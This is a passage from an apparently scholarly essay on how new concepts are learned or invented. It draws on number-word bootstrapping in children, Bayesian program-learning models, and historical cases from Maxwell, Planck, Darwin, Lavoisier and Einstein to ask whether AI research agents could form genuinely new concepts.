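The psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in 2006 that the evidence available to a child doesn't determine what the later number words mean. The numbers might start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. Everything a child knows about "one", "two" and "three" fits this looping system just as well. Children never seem to choose it, so the critics concluded that children must already have something equivalent to the natural numbers.

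The philosopher Georges Rey raised a related objection in 2014. He called a concept "manifest" if a person can use it now, and "possessed" if the person could ever come to use it. To infer that each number word means one more than the last, a child must be able to represent that hypothesis. On Rey's account, the child therefore possessed the number concepts all along, and bootstrapping only made them manifest.

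Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, replies that possession in this sense is empty, because nobody denies that people had the potential to acquire the concepts they ended up with. She compares the child to the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling finds north by watching which point the night sky turns around. When experimenters in a planetarium made the sky turn around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. A bunting can therefore learn that any of a huge number of star patterns indicates north, but it doesn't choose from a list of them stored in its head.

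Carey also cites evidence about the final inference from Alex, an African grey parrot whom Irene Pepperberg trained for over thirty years. Alex could label sets of one to six objects and knew the spoken names of the numerals 1 to 6. Pepperberg taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is a bigger number than 6, and 8 bigger than 7. Nobody had shown him seven or eight objects together with those words. Yet the first time a trainer asked him how many treats were in a set of seven, he answered correctly. When asked for the colour of the set with seven or eight blocks, he was right 11 times out of 12.

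Logically, "seven" could have meant any size above six. But every number Alex had learned fitted into a series that went up by one, so his guess was sensible. This answers the looping objection fairly well, because it suggests that experience with the early words can steer a learner towards the right rule. It doesn't fully answer Rey, because if a child's innate logic is already powerful enough to build the whole numbers, counting adds nothing to what the child could in principle express. Carey admits that this is possible, since nobody yet knows what logic infants have, and says she would withdraw her claim about expressive power if it proved true.

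### Programs that learn number words

Piantadosi and colleagues turned the debate into a computer model in which the meaning of number words is a short program that takes a set of objects and returns a word. The program can use 15 building blocks. Three test whether a set has exactly one, two or three members, and others remove objects from a set, combine logical conditions, or move to the next word on the count list. Another is recursion, which lets a program call itself.

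The model hears number words together with sets of objects, about as often as children hear them from their parents, and scores each candidate program h on the data d by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h).

P(d | h) is high if the program predicts the words well. P(h) is higher for shorter programs and lower for those that use recursion. With little data, a program that only knows "one" wins. As data builds up, programs for "two" and "three" take over, and then the model jumps to a program that handles the whole list:

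- If the set has one member, answer "one".
- Otherwise, take one object away, find the word for what is left, and answer with the next word.

Given three ducks, the program removes one, then another, reaches "one", and moves up the list twice to "three".

The model can also represent number systems that loop, and it learns them if the data support them. This answers the objection from Rips and colleagues. The learner doesn't need a built-in ban on loops. A looping program starts with a lower score because it needs an extra instruction for where to restart, and larger sets soon contradict it.

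Carey denies that the model bootstraps, and her criticisms are fairly strong. The language it starts with can already express the final program, so Fodor's first two premises hold for the model. It also tries more than 11,000 hypotheses, which she considers unrealistic for a child, and could in principle find the final program without first learning "one", "two" and "three". She agrees with Rips and colleagues that nothing in the model explains why the search uses only these 15 building blocks. Children know many other things that might be relevant. If a program has five places to fill and any block can go in any place, increasing the number of blocks from 15 to 150 raises the number of possible programs from about 760,000 to about 76 billion.

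*One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, by Das, Cheyette and colleagues, presents a newer model designed to address these criticisms. It represents bootstrapping as the invention of a new type of data, with its own states and operations. The model compares the count list with the meanings it has already learned. At the three-knower stage there are two matching steps, from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three", and treating both as "add one" makes the system more compact to store. The model then defines a new type in which five is one more than four, with no need to represent five objects.

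This version explains some facts that the older one gets wrong. For example, extra practice at counting small sets helps three-knowers make the leap, even though they already know all the words involved. That practice should have no effect under the older model, but in the newer one it gives the learner more chances to spot the analogy. The newer model is still a prototype, and it searches 75 possible number systems that the researchers wrote down in advance, including the one that children finally reach. Das and colleagues argue that people have a general ability to build new types, which is hard to use until something like a count list suggests how. If so, children could always have expressed the final number system, and the difficulty was in finding it.

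### Why the order of evidence matters

People have limited memory, so they can't consider every idea that their concepts allow. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time, so it can't state an idea that takes six. But if it first builds two useful groups of three symbols and names each group, it can state the whole idea with the two names. Both names can be defined with the symbols the mind already had, but they let it think an idea it couldn't think before.

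If people learn this way, the order in which they see evidence should matter, because they must name the parts before they can find the whole. Zhao, Bramley and Lucas (2022), in *Powering up causal generalization*, tested this with a causal rule made of simpler rules. Participants worked out the compound rule only if the training examples came in a helpful order. The group's computer model treats each causal rule as a small program that it can store and reuse as part of a larger one.

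*A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024), by the same researchers, extended this to four experiments. People who processed the same evidence in different orders formed systematically different concepts. In some orders, an early idea led them towards the wrong conclusion. The model predicted these patterns without assuming that people started with different beliefs, and it fitted their answers better than alternative models did.

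These experiments are about definable concepts, since the participants could already understand every part of the rule. But they show that a learner can have all the evidence and all the parts of a concept and still not find it. A model trained on text gets a vast amount of evidence in an order its developers choose, so some of its failures to find a concept could come from that order rather than from a limit on what it can represent.

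### From a limit of expression to a limit of search

Rule and Piantadosi go further and argue that people have no expressive power left to gain. Some very simple systems can carry out every possible computation. One of them, Rule 110, is a row of black and white squares with eight instructions for changing their colours, and it can run any program if given the right starting pattern and enough room. Someone who can follow and write every kind of program has the same ability, apart from limits of time and memory. If the mind is a computation, concepts are computations too, and such a mind can express any of them. The same reasoning applies to research agents that can write and run programs, because a general programming language has no gap like the one between addition and multiplication.

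Expressive additions are still possible on this view, because they depend on the vocabulary people are using at the time. Nobody in 1850 could spell out "gene" in the vocabulary of biology, even though biologists' brains could carry out whatever computations the concept requires. Rule and Piantadosi compare a concept to a letter on a computer, which is made of bits, not simpler letters. In the same way, the parts of a concept may be computations that aren't concepts themselves. This undermines Fodor's second premise, because a learner could build a hypothesis from parts that are not yet concepts and then test it.

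The argument's weak point is its assumption that a concept consists entirely of computation. Carey and many philosophers think the meaning of a word like "gold" depends partly on what the learner is in contact with in the world. If they are right, a program could behave correctly without its symbols referring to gold. This is less of a worry for an agent with access to experiments, because its measurements connect its symbols to things.

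If a system can express every concept, the remaining difficulty is finding the right one. Rule and Piantadosi measure this difficulty in bits. If specifying a concept takes T bits of information and a learner needs R of them from its surroundings, the learner possesses the concept to the degree T − R, and learning is whatever reduces R.

They illustrate the idea with a word processor that has 19 unlabelled buttons, each of which prints one chapter of *The Hobbit*. The full text contains about 587,000 bits, but the user only has to supply the order of the chapters, which takes about 57 bits. A user who has to find the order by trial and error still faces about 120 million billion possibilities, and trying a million of them every second would take nearly 3,900 years. If a bell rings whenever the next chapter is correct, the user needs at most 19 tries for the first chapter, 18 for the second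 and so on, which makes 190 in all. Both users can express the same texts, but only the one with the bell can recognise a good partial answer.

Science rarely provides such a signal. The first person to use a new concept may see no proof of its worth until somebody has built a theory around it, and a model is in the same position when an automatic check accepts only finished answers. A learner can also come across a good idea and fail to notice. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) argues that chance can help. A mind that generates hypotheses at random may produce one it couldn't have produced on demand, just as a beginner at darts may hit the bullseye once without being able to do it again. If it recognises the hypothesis as a good one and keeps it, it has learned a concept by testing hypotheses without having the concept beforehand. Language models also generate text by random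 sampling, so they could escape Fodor's circle in this way.

Most searches are not blind. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* that people improve their overall picture of the world by making small random changes to it and recombining its parts. This makes the search manageable, but it makes a concept easy to reach only if the intermediate steps are also useful.

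Fodor's argument therefore gives no reason to think that AI systems cannot in principle form new concepts, though they may still be very bad at finding them.

### What bootstrapping takes

Carey's account and the computer models suggest four ingredients: placeholder symbols, analogy, feedback and lasting memory. A machine that lacked one of them might still gain new concepts in another way. In *Beyond the building blocks model*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but add that bootstrapping is neither the only way to do so nor a single process. In Carey's own example of an easier way, a person sees a kangaroo for the first time and immediately forms a concept of that kind of animal.

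Text-trained models have plenty of placeholders because their training text is full of terms and statements connecting those terms. But people supplied nearly all of these, so the models are in the same position as the child with the count list. A model can also coin its own terms, but it is harder to choose one that will be worth years of work, as Kepler did with *vis motrix*.

Lining up two structures may not be very hard in itself. Carey describes an experiment in which four young macaques learned that symbols later in a list of 21 earned them more juice. They learned separately that larger groups of dots also earned more. The first time they had to choose between a symbol and a group of dots, they picked whichever was worth more, though they hadn't been trained to connect the two orderings. A research agent has read about far more structures than any person, so it has more possible analogies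 to use but also more useless ones to reject.

Proof checkers and experiments test individual claims, so an agent still has to decide for itself whether a concept that has led to a few correct claims is worth developing.

Current agents differ from children most in memory. A child who has learned what "two" means but not "three" keeps the meaning of "two" for months while working on "three", and that knowledge changes which ideas come to mind next. When an agent saves a definition in a file, the definition lowers R, in Rule and Piantadosi's terms, only for an agent that has the file open. For the concept to shape how a model thinks without the file, developers would have to train the model, or its successor, on what the agent wrote.

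## Historical cases: field, quantum, natural selection and oxygen

Unlike children learning to count, scientists who introduce a new concept have no teacher who already understands it. Four well-documented cases show what they relied on instead: James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field, Max Planck's quantum, Charles Darwin's natural selection and Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen. For each case, we can ask what was already in print, what came from instruments or handling physical objects, what the inventor did, which old categories the new concept replaced, and who else came close. The answers matter for AI because a model trained on text has little besides the printed record to work from.

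### Maxwell's vortices and wheels

In the 1850s most physicists in continental Europe treated electric and magnetic forces like gravity, as one body acting on another across empty space. Wilhelm Weber had built an impressive theory on this basis. Michael Faraday, who knew little mathematics, thought that the space between the bodies transmitted the forces. He pictured this space as full of lines of force, like the curves that iron filings form around a magnet.

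Faraday did much of his thinking at the laboratory bench. *How Do Scientists Think?* (Nersessian, 2024) describes how he studied a magnetised needle hanging near a current-carrying wire. The needle seemed to move back and forth. Faraday sketched its positions in the margins of his diary, revised the sketches as he experimented, and concluded that the needle was really circling the wire. In 1845 he discovered that a magnetic field rotates the plane in which polarised light vibrates. William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) concluded from this in 1856 that something in the field must itself be rotating.

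All this was in print by 1861, along with hints of a link between electromagnetism and light. Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had measured the ratio between the electrostatic and electromagnetic units of charge, which is a speed, and Gustav Kirchhoff had noticed that signals in an ideal wire should travel at about the speed of light. Faraday had speculated that light might be a vibration of his lines of force.

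Maxwell first compared Faraday's lines of force to the flow of an imaginary fluid. According to Heimann's "Maxwell and the modes of consistent representation" (1970), Maxwell already believed in 1856 that the lines represented a real physical state but didn't discuss what that state was. He tried to specify it in "On Physical Lines of Force", which he published in instalments in 1861 and 1862.

Maxwell started with vortices, tubes of spinning fluid lined up along the lines of force. A spinning fluid bulges outwards and shortens along its axis, so each tube pulls along its length and pushes sideways. This accounted for how magnets attract and repel. But neighbouring vortices spin in the same direction, so their surfaces move in opposite directions where they touch, and friction should stop them. Engineers solve the same problem in gear trains with an idle wheel, which sits between two gears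 and lets them turn the same way. Maxwell therefore put layers of tiny round particles between the vortices.

Besides preventing friction, the particles let Maxwell model electric current. They turn on the spot if the vortices on both sides spin equally fast, but if one side spins faster, it drags them along, and Maxwell identified this movement with the current. The model also reproduced induction, the brief current that appears in one wire when a current starts in another. The first current sets nearby vortices spinning, but those further out take time to catch up. Until they do, the particles between them roll in the opposite direction to the first current.

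Next, Maxwell made the vortices elastic. *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* notes that his reasons were partly mechanical. In an insulator the particles can't travel, but they can push against the elastic vortices and shift slightly. While the shift is growing, it acts as a small current, so Maxwell added it to the law that relates currents to magnetism. In modern notation,

curl H = J + ∂D/∂t,

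where H is the magnetic field, J the ordinary current and D the displacement. Without the last term, the law breaks down for a circuit that charges two metal plates, because current flows in the wires but not across the gap between the plates.

An elastic medium also carries waves. In a material with stiffness m and density ρ, sideways waves travel at v = √(m/ρ). Density in the model corresponds to the magnetic constant μ, and stiffness to 1/ε, where ε measures how easily an insulator takes up displacement. The speed is therefore

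v = 1/√(με),

which Maxwell could calculate from Weber and Kohlrausch's measurement. He got 193,088 miles per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as 195,647, a difference of 1.3%. Maxwell told Thomson that he had worked out the equations in the country, before he had any idea that the two speeds were so close. He concluded that light was a wave in the same medium that produced electricity and magnetism.

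### Building an analogy

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, explains how an analogy can lead to a prediction like this. A person pairs the objects in a familiar case, the source, with those in a less familiar one, the target. The relations between the objects must match, but their appearance hardly matters. Nersessian (2002), in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, lists Gentner's three criteria for a good analogy: it preserves relations, pairs items consistently, and maps whole systems of connected relations, especially causal and mathematical ones. If part of such a system has no counterpart in the target yet, the reasoner can carry it over as a guess. Maxwell had matched the density and elasticity of his medium to electrical quantities. Those two properties together produce waves, so it was natural to carry over waves as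 well.

The source of an analogy strongly affects what people infer. Nersessian cites a study in which people pictured electricity either as flowing water or as a teeming crowd. The researchers traced specific conclusions about circuits, including wrong ones, to the picture each person used.

Structure mapping describes how a person draws an analogy once they have both a source and a target. But Maxwell couldn't recall his source, a system of elastic vortices separated by idle wheels, because nobody had ever described one. Nersessian argues that scientists facing a really new problem often have to build the source themselves. Maxwell took vortices from the mechanics of continuous materials and idle wheels from the mechanics of machines, and he used the known electrical experiments to decide what to change. Each version of the model exposed a problem that led him to the next version.

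On this basis, Nersessian proposes that new concepts come from building and revising models. She treats a concept as a set of constraints on the models someone can build. The concept of a spring, for example, allows any number of coils but requires the spring to push back when squeezed. A model that combines constraints from several fields can behave in ways that none of those fields would have suggested. The scientist then abstracts from this model by ignoring the details that don't matter. A physicist can, for instance, consider only what one spring shares with everything that oscillates in the same way. Maxwell did something similar in 1865, when he rederived his equations from general principles of mechanics, without relying on vortices.

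Nersessian's account fits the 1861–62 papers well and shows why a list of Maxwell's sources doesn't explain the displacement current. But it has limits, because published papers give a tidied version of the reasoning behind them, and Nersessian writes that model-building follows no recipe and offers no guarantee of success. In an abstract for her talk *Maxwell and "the Method of Physical Analogy"*, she recalls her surprise at how many commentators had dismissed Maxwell's analogies as "merely suggestive".

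### Could anyone have skipped the wheels?

Edmund Whittaker wrote in 1910 that the 1865 paper displayed Maxwell's system without the scaffolding he had used to build it. *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era* (2019) described the model as something Maxwell discarded once it had served its purpose. Mendoza Urán (2026), in *The Whittaker-Maxwell Scaffolding*, objects that Maxwell removed only the vortices and wheels. Maxwell kept a medium with moving parts and elasticity, and compared the momentum of a current to that of a flywheel. He insisted that the energy was in the space around the bodies, adding, "I wish to be understood literally." Mendoza Urán instead compares the model to a paper template for sheet metal, which determines the metal's shape even though the worker throws it away.

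This comparison describes Maxwell's own work better than scaffolding does. The historian Daniel Siegel had already shown in 1991 how closely the displacement current depended on the vortices. But Mendoza Urán goes too far in also claiming that a different template would have produced a different result. In 1867 the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz published an electromagnetic theory of light that used no vortices or medium. He assumed that electrical effects take time to travel. Physicists today also derive Maxwell's equations in other ways.

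Lorenz's work is also a problem for part of Nersessian's account. In *Conceptual Change* (Nersessian, 2009), she argues that Maxwell's surroundings help explain why he derived the field equations and physicists on the Continent did not. He had learned geometrical methods in Scotland and mathematical physics in Cambridge, he knew Thomson's analogies, and he lived in a country fascinated by machines. These facts explain his route, but Lorenz, a Dane without that background, reached electromagnetic waves by a different one. However, Lorenz didn't adopt the idea that space itself stores the energy. That idea is central to the field concept, and it broke down the old division between active bodies and inert empty space.

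Another near miss shows that having the right analogy isn't enough. In 1858, Hermann von Helmholtz compared vortices in a fluid to wires carrying currents, apparently without Maxwell knowing of it. Bokulich discusses how both men drew on the similarity between fluid flow and electromagnetism in *Maxwell, Helmholtz, and the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Method of Physical Analogy*. But Helmholtz used electricity to understand fluids, while Maxwell matched vortices to magnetic lines to understand electricity.

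Maxwell needed little new evidence for his work on the model, though he looked for some. In 1861 he built an apparatus to detect the spin inside an electromagnet and found nothing.

### Planck's symbol without its concept

The mix of frequencies in the light inside a hot, closed cavity depends only on the temperature. From 1895, Planck tried to explain this mix with a model in which tiny electrical resonators exchange energy with the light. His larger aim was to explain why heat processes run in only one direction. By 1899 he thought he had derived Wilhelm Wien's formula for the mix, which was the accepted one at the time.

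New measurements in Berlin then showed that Wien's formula failed in the far infrared. By most accounts, Heinrich Rubens told Planck the results over a visit in October 1900, and Planck had a better formula that evening. He worked with U, the average energy of a resonator, and S, its entropy. Wien's formula made the second derivative of S proportional to 1/U, while the infrared data required 1/U². Planck chose a simple expression that behaves like the first when U is small and like the second when U is large:

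d²S/dU² = −a / [U(b + U)].

Since dS/dU equals 1/T, where T is temperature, integrating gives

U = b / (e^(b/aT) − 1).

This matched the measurements, but Planck had no explanation for it. In December he supplied one by borrowing a counting method that, as Nauenberg (2016) stresses, came directly from an 1877 paper by Ludwig Boltzmann. Planck divided the total energy into P equal elements and counted the ways of sharing them among N resonators:

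W = (N + P − 1)! / [(N − 1)! P!].

For example, two resonators can share three elements in four ways. The entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of ways and k is a constant. The calculation gives the right formula if each element has the energy hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant of nature. Planck's value for h was about 1% below the modern one.

In 1978 Thomas Kuhn argued that Planck had not meant that a resonator's energy comes in packets, though textbooks usually credit him with that discovery. Kuhn pointed out that Planck's derivation also used classical equations, which assume that energy varies continuously. Boltzmann had used energy elements only as an aid to counting. In 1906 Planck explicitly described these elements as ranges of energy, which would be an odd retreat if he had proposed packets in 1900.

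In an essay in *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000), Olivier Darrigol reviews the dispute and identifies a serious gap in Kuhn's case. In Boltzmann's gas theory, the size of the elements disappears from the final result. If the elements in Planck's calculation shrink to zero, the average energy becomes kT, which gives the wrong spectrum. So Planck can't simply have been copying Boltzmann. Darrigol, following Allan Needell, argues that Planck was measuring a kind of disorder inside the resonators and deliberately left their inner workings unspecified.

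Darrigol still agrees with Kuhn that Planck didn't restrict resonators to certain energies. The best evidence is a rarely quoted sentence in which Planck says that if dividing the total energy by hν doesn't give a whole number, one can take a nearby whole number. If Planck had believed that energy came in packets, he would have had no reason to allow for this. Martin Klein, Kuhn's main critic, replied that Planck may not have been clear about what he was doing and that the quanta were in his theory anyway. Both points could be true, because Planck's mathematics could have contained quanta before he believed in them.

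Kuhn credits Albert Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest with the break in 1906, though Einstein had questioned Planck's treatment of energy in letters as early as 1901. Until 1906, h was a placeholder, like a number word that a child can recite but not yet use, though h had a precise value. Planck introduced the symbol before anyone had the concept, and other physicists supplied much of its meaning. An AI system could likewise write down a useful new quantity whose meaning its readers would have to work out.

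### Darwin, Malthus and Wallace

Darwin spent nearly five years collecting specimens on HMS *Beagle*. In the spring of 1837, the ornithologist John Gould told him that his mockingbirds from different Galápagos islands belonged to separate species. That July, Darwin began his notebooks on how species change. He sketched a branching tree of descent and tried several explanations, including one in which species have limited lifespans, as individuals do. The psychologist Howard Gruber traced these attempts in *Darwin on Man* (1974) and found a long series of theories and revisions instead of one sudden insight.

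In September 1838 Darwin read Thomas Malthus's essay on population. Malthus had argued that an unchecked human population doubles every 25 years and that food supplies can't keep up. He saw the resulting struggle mainly as a limit on human progress. Darwin applied it to every species and realized that if individuals differ slightly and pass on their differences, the struggle will preserve useful differences and gradually change the species.

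Darwin had also been reading about animal breeders, who choose which animals to mate. Historians disagree about whether the comparison with breeding led him to natural selection or helped him explain it afterwards. Either way, natural selection could be defined in 1838 using terms his readers already had, which is why Thomas Huxley could react to it with "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!" It did require giving up the idea of a species as a fixed type, with individual differences as unimportant departures from it.

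Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same idea in 1858, after recalling the same essay by Malthus. Patrick Matthew had already described the principle in 1831, in the appendix to a book about growing timber for warships. Hardly anyone noticed, and Darwin learned of it only after publishing *On the Origin of Species*. Even a clear statement of a concept may therefore have no effect if it isn't connected to a problem that readers care about.

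### Priestley's gas and Lavoisier's oxygen

In August 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on red mercuric oxide and collected a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. He later put a mouse in the gas, and it lasted half an hour, about twice as long as he expected a mouse to survive in the same amount of ordinary air.

Priestley explained oxygen with the existing theory of combustion. Chemists believed that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston into the air, and that a flame goes out when the air can't absorb any more. Priestley reasoned that a gas that supports burning unusually well must contain very little phlogiston, so he called it "dephlogisticated air". He had isolated a new gas and described it without any new basic concept. Carl Wilhelm Scheele had produced the gas earlier, in Sweden, and also explained it with phlogiston.

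Lavoisier was working on a different problem. He had found in 1772 that sulphur and phosphorus get heavier when they burn, which is hard to explain if burning releases something from them. Priestley told him about the new gas over dinner in Paris in October 1774. At first Lavoisier took it for a pure form of ordinary air. He gradually came to see it as the part of the air that combines with whatever is burning.

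In one experiment, Lavoisier made mercury absorb part of the air and then release it. He heated mercury in a closed vessel for twelve days, until red powder formed and the 50 cubic inches of air had shrunk by 7 or 8. The remaining air put out candles. He then heated 45 grains of the powder more strongly and got back 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of Priestley's gas.

Phlogiston chemists thought that a metal was a compound of its powder and phlogiston. Lavoisier reversed this classification, treating the metal as the simple substance and the powder as a compound of metal and oxygen. He also wrongly believed that all acids contain oxygen, so he gave it a name meaning "acid-former". Kuhn used this history to argue that nobody can say exactly when oxygen was discovered. An automated laboratory could produce a new substance and describe it in the old terms, as Priestley did with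 oxygen.

### Multiple discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases: 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Aguilar and Aguirre mention the philosopher C. S. Peirce's similar observation that scientists who agree on certain constraints reach the same conclusion without communicating. If so, the published record might almost contain a new concept once the necessary earlier work is done, and a machine that had read everything should be able to find it.

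The four cases give this claim mixed support. Wallace is a good example in its favour, and Lorenz a partial one. Scheele and Priestley both found the gas without arriving at the concept of oxygen. How many discoveries count as multiple also depends on how loosely one describes them. Kuhn examined twelve people who had supposedly all discovered the conservation of energy and found that no two of them had said the same thing.

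Merton's numbers don't prove that ripe ideas are inevitable, either. The historian Derek de Solla Price modelled discovery as a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random. On average, two people would reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three people in 61 and four people in 15, which is close to Merton's figures. But nobody would reach for about 368 of the apples. If science works at all like this, many concepts within reach have gone undiscovered, and a system that can make far more attempts than people can might find some of them.

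A more serious objection is that co-discoverers have usually shared much more than books. Darwin and Wallace had both spent years collecting animals far from Europe and had seen similar species replace one another from place to place. Lavoisier heard about Priestley's gas from Priestley himself. Scientists trained in the same period also share skills that nobody writes down. Their agreement therefore can't show that the texts alone were enough to lead them to the discovery.

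### What each case needed

| | Field | Quantum | Natural selection | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful material in print | Faraday's findings, a measured constant | Boltzmann's counting method | Malthus, works on breeding | Earlier work on burning and gases |
| New observations | Few | Infrared measurements by colleagues | Specimens from a long voyage | Weights and volumes of gases |
| Main step | Building and revising a mechanical model | Fitting a formula, then borrowing a method to justify it | Applying an argument about people to all species | Tracking a gas into and out of a metal |
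| Category that broke | Empty space as inactive | Energy as continuous | Species as fixed types | Metals as compounds |
| Time taken | 1856–1865 | 1900 to at least 1906 | 1837–1859 | 1772–1789 |
| Who else came close | Lorenz | Einstein and Ehrenfest completed it | Matthew, Wallace | Scheele and Priestley, for the gas only |

A text-trained model without tools could use everything in the first row, but it couldn't make its own observations. Someone would have had to give it the infrared results, and it couldn't have weighed a gas or noticed an unlabelled difference between two birds. A research agent with access to live data and an automated laboratory could do some of this. It could also write a simulation of vortices and wheels, run it and change the parts that failed. Nersessian thinks scientists reason with mental models that draw on perception and movement, which might put a system trained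 only on text at a disadvantage. But she also treats sketches and instruments as part of scientific thinking, and a simulation could play the same role for an agent.

Maxwell, Darwin and Lavoisier worked on their concepts for years, through versions that were wrong or incomplete. An agent would have to judge which of its unfinished ideas to keep developing, as Kepler did with his *vis motrix*.

Planck did no experiments of his own on the radiation, Darwin used almost no mathematics, and Lavoisier built nothing like Maxwell's imaginary machine, so none of those activities is necessary for every new concept. But these four successes can't show how often any method works. Lavoisier's list of simple substances included oxygen, but it also included caloric, a heat fluid that doesn't exist. Thomson used the same kind of fluid mechanics that had helped Maxwell. In 1867, after seeing Peter Guthrie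 Tait's experiments with smoke rings, he proposed that atoms were rings of spinning ether. A ring in a perfect fluid would last forever, as atoms seemed to, and physicists spent years developing the theory before they gave it up.

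## General relativity and the argument that language models could not have invented it

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his case against invention by language models on another historical example, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein once sketched discovery for a friend as a cycle: an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, then deductions that scientists can check against experience. *LLMs can’t jump* asks whether an AI system with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity, and answers that current language models could not. The argument has five premises:

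1. When Einstein started, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the measurements almost perfectly, so a system that learns by reducing its errors had no reason to replace it.
2. Deduction could not have supplied the new theory's axioms, because deduction has to start from axioms.
3. The axioms therefore came from abduction, which goes from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it.
4. Einstein's abduction depended on imagining a bodily experience, that of falling.
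5. Language models learn from text and have no bodily experience to draw on.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained the three kinds of inference with a bag of beans. Suppose all the beans in a bag are white (the rule), some beans came from this bag (the case), and those beans are white (the result). Deduction infers the result with certainty from the rule and the case. Induction infers the rule from cases and results, as when someone draws many handfuls of white beans and concludes that the whole bag is white. Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result, as when someone finds white beans on a table next to a bag of white beans and guesses that they came from the bag.

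That guess is easy because the bag is already in the room. Zahavy extends abduction to cover guessing a new rule, which is much harder. Peirce later described abduction more generally: a surprising fact C is observed, C would be a matter of course if A were true, so there is reason to suspect A. In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that A already appears in the second step, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference begins. Peirce's formula is therefore a way to judge a hypothesis, not to come up with one. Calling Einstein's step an abduction doesn't explain it, so the explanation has to come from the claim about bodily experience.

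### From local time to curved spacetime

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, rests on two postulates. The laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and light in empty space has the same speed c for all of them. If one observer moves at speed v relative to another, the postulates imply that their times are related by

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

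where x is the position of an event along the direction of motion. Suppose two lightning bolts strike at the same moment for one observer, 300,000 kilometres apart. For an observer travelling between those places at 60% of the speed of light, the strikes happen three-quarters of a second apart.

The formula was not entirely new. Hendrik Lorentz had introduced a quantity called "local time" as a mathematical aid. In 1900 Henri Poincaré showed that moving observers who set their clocks by exchanging light signals would read this local time. But Poincaré thought that clocks at rest in the ether, the supposed medium of light, showed the true time. Einstein dropped that distinction and treated local time as simply time, so physicists had the symbol before they had the concept, as they did with Planck's h.

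Special relativity left out gravity and acceleration. In 1907, while writing a review of the theory, Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. He proposed that a uniform gravitational field is physically equivalent to uniform acceleration. He later illustrated this with a closed box, now usually described as a lift, accelerating through deep space. When a physicist inside lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, as objects do on Earth.

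In 1912 Einstein asked his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, for help. Grossmann knew that Bernhard Riemann and others had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces. Together they found nearly the right equations, but they wrongly concluded that these did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The historian John Norton, who studied Einstein's notebook from this period, traced the mistake partly to false expectations about what a weak, unchanging field should look like. Their 1913 theory used other equations, and Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that it would shift Mercury's orbit by 18 arcseconds per century. The unexplained shift was about 43.

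Einstein returned to the curvature equations in 1915 and presented four papers in four weeks. On 18 November he derived the correct shift for Mercury, and on 25 November he presented the final field equations:

Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, the right side describes the matter and energy in it, and κ is a constant. In this theory gravity is no longer a force, and a falling body follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime. Mathematicians already had the concept of curvature, but the idea that geometry is a physical quantity that matter can change was new.

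### How much error was there to learn from?

Zahavy is right that Newton's theory was extremely accurate, but he gets some historical details wrong. He says that experiments had confirmed that inertial mass (resistance to acceleration) and gravitational mass (response to gravity) were equal to one part in a billion. In 1889, Loránd Eötvös had reported agreement to about one part in 20 million. His group later made measurements accurate to a few parts in a billion, but these were not published in full until 1922. Einstein recalled in 1933 that he had probably not known of Eötvös's experiments when he first relied on the equality.

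The one known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, an ellipse that slowly turns. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier found that it turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The difference is about 43 arcseconds per century. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the difference is less than one ten-millionth of the angle it covers, and it would add very little to the error of a model trained to predict the planet's position. But the orbit itself turns by only about 575 arcseconds per century, and the pull of the other planets explains roughly 532 of them, so Newton's theory gets the rate of turning wrong by 7%. Whether the error is large enough to be worth learning from depends on which quantity the learner has chosen to predict.

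Einstein had noticed this error, and in December 1907 he wrote to Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit with a relativistic theory of gravity. Zahavy expects that an AI driven by data compression would have patched Newton's theory instead, for example by adding the hidden planet Vulcan. Many astronomers did look for patches. Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in the inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016, and Hugo von Seeliger blamed dust near the Sun. So the data alone did not lead experts to a new theory, but explaining Mercury's orbit was one of Einstein's goals from the start.

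The conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity was a much stronger signal, and it needed no measurements. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, but under special relativity, published in 1905, observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant. Anyone who read the journals could see that the two theories could not both be right. Poincaré had already sketched a law in which gravity travels at the speed of light. In 1912 Max Abraham published a theory that gave up the constant speed of light, and Gunnar Nordström published one that kept it.

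Zahavy grants that an AI system could find this kind of contradiction in the literature, much as programs find bugs in code. This is a big concession, because the lack of error is a problem for a system that only fits curves to data, but a research agent can also look for inconsistencies between theories. Zahavy's remaining point is that a system could find a contradiction without being able to resolve it.

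### How far deduction could go

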